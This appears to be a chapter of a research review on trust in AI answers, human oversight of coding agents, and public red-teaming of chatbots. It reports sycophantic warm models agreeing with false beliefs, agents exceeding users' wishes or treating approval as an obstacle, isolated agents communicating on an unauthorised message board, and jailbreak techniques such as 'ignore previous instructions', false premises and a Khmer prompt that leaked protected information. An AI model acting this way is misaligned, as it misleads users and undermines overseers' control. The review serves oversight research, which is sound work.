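Most of the displays so far changed what people could see, but designers can also present the same facts differently, for example with a humanlike voice, a longer answer or a friendlier tone. Critics worry that this makes people trust AI systems too much. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) points out that most chatbots write informally and in the first person. LSE's *Should we trust the voice of AI* quotes a researcher who thinks people may respond to a humanlike voice as they would to a person, even when they know it comes from a machine.

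Some experiments on these features measured only how much people said they trusted an answer, while others recorded whether they accepted wrong ones.

### Voices, names and the word "I"

A chatbot can resemble a person in its looks, name or way of talking. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) contrasts a photo of a person with a picture of a computer, the name "David" with "bot#156", and friendly small talk with dry instructions. Products often combine these cues, so researchers have to vary them separately to learn which one matters.

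Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested two cues on 2,165 American adults. Each person asked a pretend chatbot 20 prewritten questions about medicines, health, careers, travel and cooking. About half only read the answers, and the rest also heard them in a computer-generated voice. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

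People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate and the system as slightly more human, by less than one point on a scale that went up to 25. But they didn't rate it as more trustworthy overall, and they were about as likely to say they would check the answers elsewhere. The word "I" had no general effect, though it made answers about medicines seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate.

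All of these results are ratings. The study didn't vary whether the answers were right, so it can't show whether a voice makes people believe more errors. Cohn and colleagues still recommend using a voice only when the model is very likely to be right. That recommendation goes further than their evidence, and following it would be a loss to people who find it hard to read a screen.

The finding about voice does seem reliable. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 1,530 people from four generations. According to Google Research, where some of the team worked, the voice again raised perceived accuracy, by a similar amount in each generation, and using "I" again made no general difference.

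How human a chatbot seems is also separate from how much people trust it. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) found that a more humanlike design made a chatbot seem more human to people in every country sampled, but raised trust in only some of those countries. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,000 conversations and found that a chatbot's warmth predicted both how human it seemed and how much people trusted it, while its competence predicted only trust.

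### Good looks and long answers

The idea that polish misleads people is older than chatbots. In 1995, Masaaki Kurosu and Kaori Kashimura showed 252 people 26 layouts for a cash machine. People expected the layouts they found more beautiful to be easier to use (a correlation of about 0.59). In 2000, Noam Tractinsky and colleagues had people use a simulated cash machine and found that its looks affected how usable they said it was, but its actual usability did not.

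These studies measured people's opinions of the machine, not whether an attractive layout would lead someone to accept a wrong bank balance. Testing this with AI would require putting errors in both a plain display and a polished one.

The evidence on answer length is better. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a language model was to have answered a question correctly. Participants saw the model's answer, usually with an explanation, but not the probability the model gave to that answer (its internal confidence).

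In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, that internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, so the explanations had lost most of the useful information.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For one of the models, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest had a median of nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. Across all the models, people told right answers from wrong ones 54% of the time with the long versions and 57% with the shortest, a difference that could be due to chance.

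Steyvers and colleagues also measured calibration error, the typical gap between how sure people are and how often the answers are right. They sorted the answers into groups by people's confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. Suppose someone is 90% sure of 60 answers and 60% sure of another 40, and half the answers in each group are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28. If a notice told her that the system was right half the time, she could say 50% for everything and cut her error to zero without knowing which answers to reject.

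People in the study were generally too confident in the models' multiple-choice answers. This may be partly because the researchers chose many questions that were hard for the models, which were right only 50% to 63% of the time. The study mostly measured stated confidence, but on the multiple-choice questions people also picked an answer, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. They had little specialist knowledge, so deferring to the model was often reasonable.

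### Training a model to be warm

Warmth could cause harm in two ways. It might make a system's answers worse, or it might make people more willing to accept them.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real chatbot conversations, rewrote the replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on them. They then asked both the original and the warmer versions 1,625 questions about medicine, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

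The warm models' error rates were higher by 7.4 percentage points on average. The rise was smallest for trivia (4.9 points) and largest for medicine (8.6). It also depended on what else the user wrote:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

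In one example, a user writes that they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the claim, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees with it. This failure is serious because the user is upset, mistaken and probably less inclined to check the answer.

In their press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say that warmth made chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". That figure describes the worst cases, and the average of 7.4 points is a better guide. The tests measured how often the models were wrong, but no users took part, so the results don't show how often anyone would believe the errors.

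To check that training itself hadn't caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 13 points lower to three points higher than before. An earlier version of the article, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), also tested instructing two models to be warm. The instructions had weaker and less consistent effects, though error rates rose by as much as 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs.

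### A dispute about the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data did the damage. They trained three models on a larger set of conversations, once with the replies rewritten warmly and once with the original replies. Averaging their results for the three models, on tests that both teams used, gives:

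| Test | Accuracy lost with original replies (points) | Accuracy lost with warm replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Trivia | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Medicine | 5.0 | 5.3 |

On these tests, warmth added almost nothing to the harm from training. Shi and colleagues suggest that training on long, casual conversations prepares models poorly for short factual questions. That doesn't explain why the cold models, which also trained on such conversations, did about as well as before. The conflict may come from the original replies, which were taken from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. If an early version of ChatGPT wrote them, copying its answers could have made newer models less accurate whatever their tone.

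Shi and colleagues' test of sycophancy also could not have shown warmth making the three models much worse, because they already gave the flattering answer at least 93% of the time before any extra training.

Some of their own results conflict with this. They built a second training set with material closer to the tests, and models trained on its warm version mostly kept their accuracy. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, all three models' scores fell, by 23, 9 and 13 points. When the tone was warm only for emotional support, two models' scores fell by 8 and 6 points and the third rose by 20. There was no neutral version for comparison, so these results are also inconclusive.

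Telling a model to be warm avoids the dispute about training data, because the model doesn't change. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm throughout, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. Of the instructions they tried, telling it to be warm only about emotional matters gave the best trivia score. But another model did much better at maths when told to be warm, perhaps because the detailed instructions helped it reason. Warmth probably can reduce accuracy, but designers may be able to avoid much of the loss by limiting warmth to conversations that call for it.

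### Whether warmth wins agreement

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) varied a chatbot's tone while keeping the content of its answers the same. In the experiment, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The chatbot suggested an answer to each, and half its suggestions were wrong. The neutral version just gave its answer, while the warm version began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended by offering to explore the topic together. People could also search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

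The odds that people chose the chatbot's wrong answer were roughly twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance with the warm one, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 80%. This result is more relevant to safety than the ratings of voices because it measures behaviour.

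The odds of accepting a right answer rose by nearly as much, though that increase could be due to chance. The warm tone may therefore have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general. It didn't clearly lower their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. With four options to choose from, someone who rejects one wrong answer can easily pick another wrong one.

In this experiment, a friendly manner made no clear difference to whether people sent the chatbot a message or looked for other sources. It might still be useful if it encouraged people to ask more questions. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit, and six trivia questions are a poor test of whether a worried patient will ask about an embarrassing symptom. Checking was mostly a personal habit, as 82 of the 199 participants opened ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did.

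### Wording that expresses doubt

A chatbot's wording can also make people more careful. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), before some of them ran the experiment with Theta. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could use other sources, and most also saw answers from an AI system that was wrong half the time. For one group, half the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

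People who sometimes saw "I'm not sure" agreed with the system 75% of the time, compared with 81% for people who never saw any doubt. Their own answers were right more often, 73% of the time compared with 64%. The impersonal wording had smaller effects that could be due to chance. A further analysis separated right answers from wrong ones. Because there were only two options, anyone who got a question wrong when the system did had given the same wrong answer:

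| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 78% | 35% |
| AI answers, never with doubt | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group: answers without doubt | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group: answers with doubt | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group: answers without doubt | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group: answers with doubt | 83% | 52% |

The first row shows how often people without the AI system reached the same answer by themselves.

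The researchers added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so the phrases didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Yet agreement with wrong answers fell by more than agreement with right ones, probably because doubt prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. Even with the warnings, people agreed with far more wrong answers than they would have reached without the system.

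People who saw doubt expressed in the first person were also less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no doubt). This gives a company that wants people to come back a reason to leave out expressions of doubt.

Expressions of doubt should work better if they appear when the model is unsure. Steyvers and colleagues looked at cases in which an explanation's wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's confidence in the model's answers matched its accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers didn't improve, presumably because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. Someone who can look up the answer would benefit more.

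Wording needs testing too. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's". They relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time but on "I'm pretty certain it's" 80% of the time, although most speakers would treat the two phrases as the same.

### When trust pays

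Kim and colleagues' figures can also show when people are better off with an AI system. Let p be the share of its answers that are right. If people with and without the system kept behaving as they did in the experiment, their expected accuracy would be

with AI: 0.885 × p + 0.330 × (1 − p)

without AI: 0.779 × p + 0.647 × (1 − p)

People do equally well with and without the system when p, the probability that it is right, is about 0.75. Below that, they do better without it, as they did in the experiment. If the system were right 95% of the time, people would get about 86% of the questions right with it and 77% without it. Experiments that make half the answers wrong are useful for studying errors, but they make trusting the system look less reasonable than it often is.

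Distrust also causes mistakes. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject a correct answer. Making an interface less pleasant wouldn't fix this, and confusing wording like that in Chrome's old warning could easily cause more mistakes.

Of the features meant to please users, a warm tone has the best evidence of making people accept wrong answers, but that evidence comes from one modestly sized experiment. A voice makes answers seem more accurate, and longer answers make people more confident in them, but these studies don't show that either leads people to accept more errors. Attractive layouts mainly improve people's opinion of the product. The word "I" has no consistent effect by itself, but it matters more in phrases like "I'm not sure".

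Warmth could also matter more than either of its effects alone suggests, because they multiply. Suppose a neutral chatbot gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and its user accepts half of those wrong answers, so she believes ten of them. If warmth raised the number of wrong answers to 27 and her chance of accepting each one to 67%, she would believe about 18.

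## How people supervise deployed AI systems

In most of the experiments with AI agents, participants knew their job was to check the agent's work. Outside the laboratory, people usually do this checking while trying to finish other work. The best records of it come from coding agents, because the companies that sell them can log each permission request and the user's answer. Many of these users write software for a living, so the public would probably find the same requests harder to judge.

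### Approval prompts in coding agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission by default before it ran most commands or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to a later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. A plan describes what the agent will build, and the user usually has an opinion about that. A request to run `python3 setup.py` gives the user much less information to judge. The command looks routine, but as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, approving it allows any code in that file to run.

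By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it act without approving each action themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for everything in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is the work it does between one stop and the next), and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

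### Fatigue or a change of method

One explanation is that people get so many requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. In Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1 111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), a journalist tried a coding agent on its default setting and had to approve nine actions in one small test and 13 in another. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission, 48% said they read requests carefully and 34% said they had become less careful over time.

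Anthropic's study of agent autonomy gives another explanation for experienced users' habits. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The surveys lend this some support, since 69% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents. Counting only interruptions, however, misses a lot of supervision. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real coding sessions and found that users pushed back in half of all turns, counting corrections and reports of failure as well as interruptions.

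The approval rate doesn't show whether users review requests carefully. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous. A careful user who refuses 90% of the dangerous requests and 3% of the harmless ones will approve 96.9% of all requests. A careless user who refuses 3% of all requests at random will approve 97.0%. Software can also have a high approval rate, even though it never gets tired. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that approves about 99% of the requests it gets.

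The interruption rate is nearly as ambiguous. Suppose that 40 of 100 experienced users approve everything automatically and never look, while the other 60 approve each action by hand and interrupt 15% of turns. If they all take the same number of turns, the average interruption rate is 9%, even though nobody has switched from approving each action to monitoring. Anthropic's published averages don't show whether the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more help.

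Not every interruption catches a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the rise in interruptions among experienced users, saying they "don't intervene much more often".

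To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people and see whether those who stop approving each action start watching more closely. They would also need to know whether interruptions come when the agent is making a mistake, and how many harmful actions still get through. They could measure part of this by planting a dangerous request.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

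The fall looks like fatigue, though people who click without reading also reach their fiftieth request sooner, which could explain some of it. The testers worked in a test environment, where none of their own files were at risk. The experiment also did not cover people who have turned the requests off and watch the agent instead.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they review their agents' code and approve their agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the approval requests they did get, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate.

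In the same survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. So people do seem to monitor agents, but mostly to keep them on task. Monitoring is a weak defence against a command that deletes files, because the files may be gone before anyone can interrupt. For single requests, the evidence for fatigue is stronger.

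*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. How users reviewed the agents' actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do (a few involved both). Because the reports only cover cases that went wrong, they can't show how risky automatic approval usually is.

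### Software that reviews routine actions

Companies have responded by asking people to approve fewer actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without asking. A second AI model reviews riskier actions, such as most shell commands. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons longer about anything it flagged. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to the user.

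The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent's arguments couldn't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. People had much the same problem with persuasive explanations.

Anthropic gave this reviewer the same dangerous commands as its testers. The published totals give the full comparison:

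| | Software blocked the command | Software allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The software caught 937 of the 1,053 commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have raised the total only to 943. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, so it doesn't seem to catch commands by blocking everything.

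The reviewer did less well on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, missing 17% of them. With only 52 such cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history.

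Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety software had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

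OpenAI's figures are similar. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate them with 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without touching anything else. The other 720 would once have interrupted the user, but now a separate agent reviews them and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer way to do four of those, and a person hears about the other three. In tests, the reviewer caught about 90% of artificial examples of an agent overstepping its instructions.

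Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports a smaller change. Agents in its sandbox stop 40% less often than agents outside it. GitHub (2026) lets users of its Copilot agent choose among three permission levels, and on the loosest, "Autopilot", agents approve their own actions. OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because an agent trained to finish a task may treat approval as an obstacle.

People might read the few remaining requests more carefully because each one is now unusual, but nobody seems to have published data on this. In Yan's experiment, people still approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that an AI reviewer had sent them. Salerno and colleagues warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because a tired user's approvals would make it ask even less often.

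Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to analyse about 400,000 sessions and estimated that users made 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, counting only successes backed by hard evidence such as passing tests.

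That is encouraging for lay overseers. Knowing the subject helped most, so an accountant who can't program might still direct a bookkeeping script well. People new to the subject did worse. They gave up on 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. But code with a silent error can pass its tests, so some of these successes may have been failures that nobody noticed.

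### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

In the three-month study by Faas and colleagues, eight tutors on a university statistics course supervised an AI learning assistant by reading its conversations with 159 students afterwards and commenting on anything it should have done differently. This was part of their ordinary job, and each had to comment on at least five conversations a week. If they did only that minimum for 12 weeks and never reviewed the same conversation twice, they would have covered 480 of the 2,493 interactions, or about a fifth.

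The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and mentioned it less and less in their weekly meetings. In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes:

| Change | How it went |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations | Seven tutors valued the control, but the work was still repetitive |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Gave them a sense of community |
| An inbox with comments on their feedback | Tutors valued it but wanted comments more often |
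| A way to save conversations for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Useful for correcting particular mistakes, but students couldn't reply |
| One update to the assistant, based on the tutors' feedback | Tutors valued it but wanted their feedback to have a continuing effect |

The tutors supervising the course's AI assistant still couldn't tell whether their corrections mattered. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before it affected students, so the researchers used it only once during the course, to make the assistant's explanations shorter and its hints less revealing. A display suggesting that the tutors influenced the assistant every week would have been misleading. Faas and colleagues reasonably call this a problem with the oversight rather than the interface, because nothing regularly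 connected the tutors' feedback to the assistant's behavior.

The tutors also had no shared standard for a good answer. One noticed that they had criticised the assistant for something in one chat and for the opposite in another. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but someone with authority over the course has to decide how much help a student should get.

The study followed only eight people, who had about three weeks with the new features. It didn't plant errors or count how many the tutors found, so it can't show whether more satisfying work also made them better at catching mistakes.

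### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those used to choose job applicants, assess borrowers or mark exams. An ordinary coding agent isn't classed as high-risk, and a learning assistant that only discusses exercises may not be either.

A system's developers have to give overseers the means to override or stop it and an interface that lets them supervise it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. The amount of oversight should suit the risks, the setting and how independently the system acts. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

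The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a system with a good off switch could comply without an approval step. It also doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch, so a company could provide every control the article mentions and still have overseers who miss most of the mistakes.

The Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that awareness may not help much. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents isn't the same as knowing one's own habits, but a company would still be unwise to rely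 on brief training about automation bias.

As of December 2026, companies don't yet have to comply, because the EU postponed the start date for uses such as hiring and exam marking by 16 months, to December 2027.

### More agents than people can watch

Oversight under Article 14 depends on a person being able to keep up with the system. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. If 1,200 agents each took one action a minute, and the same share of actions needed approval as in OpenAI's example, they would send 5,184 approval requests an hour. Handling those requests would take 48 people working without a break, assuming 33 seconds per request, the median time with the best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

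If software reviewed the requests first and passed on three actions in every 10,000, a person would get about 22 an hour and need 12 minutes to read them. This is manageable, but the person would no longer see most of what the agents did. If the software missed 17% of the harmful actions, the person wouldn't see those either, even with a perfect display.

People who have too much to check may also use their time badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they used what they knew of the system's weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases.

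Reading a sample, as the tutors did, is more likely to catch repeated faults than rare ones. If reviewers read a random fifth of the conversations, they have a 20% chance of reading the only one that contains a particular mistake. If the mistake occurs in 20 conversations, they have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of reading at least one of them. Sampling is therefore a sensible way to find out whether an assistant habitually gives away the answers. It would do little about a single command that deletes a company's database, because a person or program has to stop that command before it runs.

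## What the public finds when it is asked to check AI systems

Eight tutors could read only a fraction of one assistant's conversations, but the millions of people who already use AI systems might help check them. Companies and researchers have involved the public through testing events, auditing tools for non-experts, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chats. Hardly any of these efforts included deliberately planted faults, so the results show what people found but not how much they missed.

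### A chatbot contest at DEF CON

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots from eight companies misbehave. This was red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' press release on Business Wire, reports that each person had 50 minutes at a laptop and 21 tasks in random order. The tasks included extracting a hidden credit card number and making the chatbot invent a place such as a mountain range. The organisers also brought in 220 community college students, so not all the participants were hackers.

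People submitted a conversation when they believed they had made a chatbot fail. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which 2,702, or 42%, were accepted (the slides give 45%). They were therefore wrong more than half the time, even though the task told them exactly which failure to look for. The prizes, three graphics cards worth $4,500 each, may have encouraged some doubtful entries.

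Success depended heavily on the task, according to ITPro Today:

| What people tried to make the chatbot do | Submissions that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Get a calculation wrong | 76% |
| Invent a place | 61% |
| Misstate or invent a US law | 45% |
| Treat majority and minority groups inconsistently | 40% |
| Say that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| Excuse human rights abuses | 20% |

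Companies replaced these chatbots long ago, so the rates are out of date. The highest rate was for a task where the public was least needed, because a computer can give a chatbot a million sums and check the answers by itself.

Contestants tried a well-known trick, telling the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, and it failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question with a false assumption worked much better. One contestant asked how the world economy was affected by Qatar being the biggest iron producer, and the chatbot answered as if this were true, although Qatar produces little iron. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the summary of the organisers' report, adds that ordinary users may mislead a chatbot in this way by accident.

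The public easily provokes this fault, because people ask questions based on mistaken beliefs every day. But the contestant presumably knew that the claim about Qatar was false, while a pensioner who misunderstands a tax rule has no way of seeing that an answer that agrees with her is wrong. The organisers seem to have anticipated this problem, because for many of the misinformation tasks they required that people could check the false claim on Wikipedia.

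### From single failures to flaws

The task at the next year's event was harder. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A flaw counted only if it contradicted the model's documentation. Suppose the documentation says that a filter stops 95% of harmful requests. One harmful request that gets through doesn't contradict this, because the developers already expect one in twenty to do so. But if 30 out of 100 harmful requests of some kind get through, the documentation is wrong.

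Participants submitted 200 reports, and the judges sent most back at the first stage, usually because they gave a single example of a failure that the developers already knew about. The judges then introduced $50 rewards for interesting single examples and kept the $500 rewards for systematic evidence. One security engineer, frustrated at first, learned to collect systematic evidence after several conversations with the judges and eventually earned $2,350.

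The interface was part of the trouble because it let people chat with the model and write a report, but not label its answers as safe or unsafe. This made it hard to show how often something went wrong. McGregor and colleagues say that adding such labels is the most powerful improvement the organisers could make. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could get away with reporting only the failures.

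Perhaps the best find came from a participant with a background in policy research, who noticed the documentation's claim that the model suited all common uses. The participant showed that the model readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, and the developers changed the documentation to rule out that use. Finding the problem required taking the claim seriously and knowing why bad legal advice matters, but not breaking into the system.

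The event also shows how much work extra overseers create. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, and the judges had to consult legal experts and look up whether chemicals were dangerous. They also ran what amounted to a help desk for two days. They suspect they coped partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and sent in similar reports. A broader public would send in more varied reports, which is the reason to invite it, but those reports would be harder to judge.

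### Events since 2024

Singapore has used public testing to check AI models in other languages as well as English. In late 2024, more than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). IMDA (2026), the government agency that ran the challenge, reports that at a later event it took just over an hour and 58 techniques to make a model give away protected information in English, but in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, it was enough to ask the model whether it knew any special words.

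This is a single comparison, and IMDA planned to publish its detailed findings later in 2026. But a team of English-speaking experts could easily miss a fault like this one, so the variety of the testers probably mattered more than their number in this case.

The DEF CON organisers have taken a more technical approach. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* offers rewards to people who show that the tests used to measure a model are incomplete or wrong. This could be very valuable, but it is much harder for participants than making a chatbot fail at arithmetic.

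### Auditing tools for people without training

IndieLabel, a web tool from Stanford, starts with the user's own judgement of what counts as a fault, whereas at a contest experts decide. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) used it to let people examine Perspective API, software that scores the toxicity of online comments to help publishers decide which to remove.

Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how a user can audit software that rates the toxicity of comments. The user rates about 20 comments from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". In about 30 seconds, the tool learns to predict how she would rate thousands of others. She chooses a topic, and a chart shows where her predicted ratings differ from the software's. She then reads the examples, picks out the ones that matter and writes a report for the developers. Auditing several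 topics takes about half an hour.

With this interface, users don't have to read thousands of comments to find the few dozen worth reporting. But some of the disagreements the tool finds will come from mistakes in its predictions of the user's views, so she has to read the examples and check that she really disagrees.

Seventeen people without technical training tried it and found the same kinds of problems that experts had already found in Perspective API, as well as some that experts had largely overlooked. Perspective API was too lenient with hatred expressed without obvious insults, and too strict with slurs that the groups they targeted now use for themselves. People who have heard such words used both ways are well placed to notice when the software is too strict with them.

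The participants didn't always agree. Some objected to a slur against people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others wanted it gone altogether. The earlier calculation with ten reviewers assumed that everyone agreed on what an error was. When people disagree, adding reviewers helps developers understand the disagreement better, but the developers still have to decide what the software should do.

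IndieLabel also can't reveal an error that the user shares. If the software rates a hateful joke as harmless and she agrees, the chart shows no disagreement and she has no reason to examine the rating.

WeAudit, a later tool, applies a similar idea to software that generates pictures. It offers worked examples, lets people see what others have tried and gives them a place to discuss it. In a study lasting several weeks, its users found subtle failures that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, and professionals said they could act on the reports, according to Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*

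### Auditors with an AI helper

Park and colleagues then tested whether AI could help lay auditors further. They gave 71 students, most of whom had never done any red-teaming, 12 minutes to find failures in a shopping chatbot alone and 12 minutes with AI help. The AI suggested messages to send, such as one from a user asking which supplements her mother could take instead of medicine she couldn't afford. It also pointed out possible failures and drafted the report.

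| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to test the chatbot | 248 | 310 |
| Messages that exposed a failure, in the student's view | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
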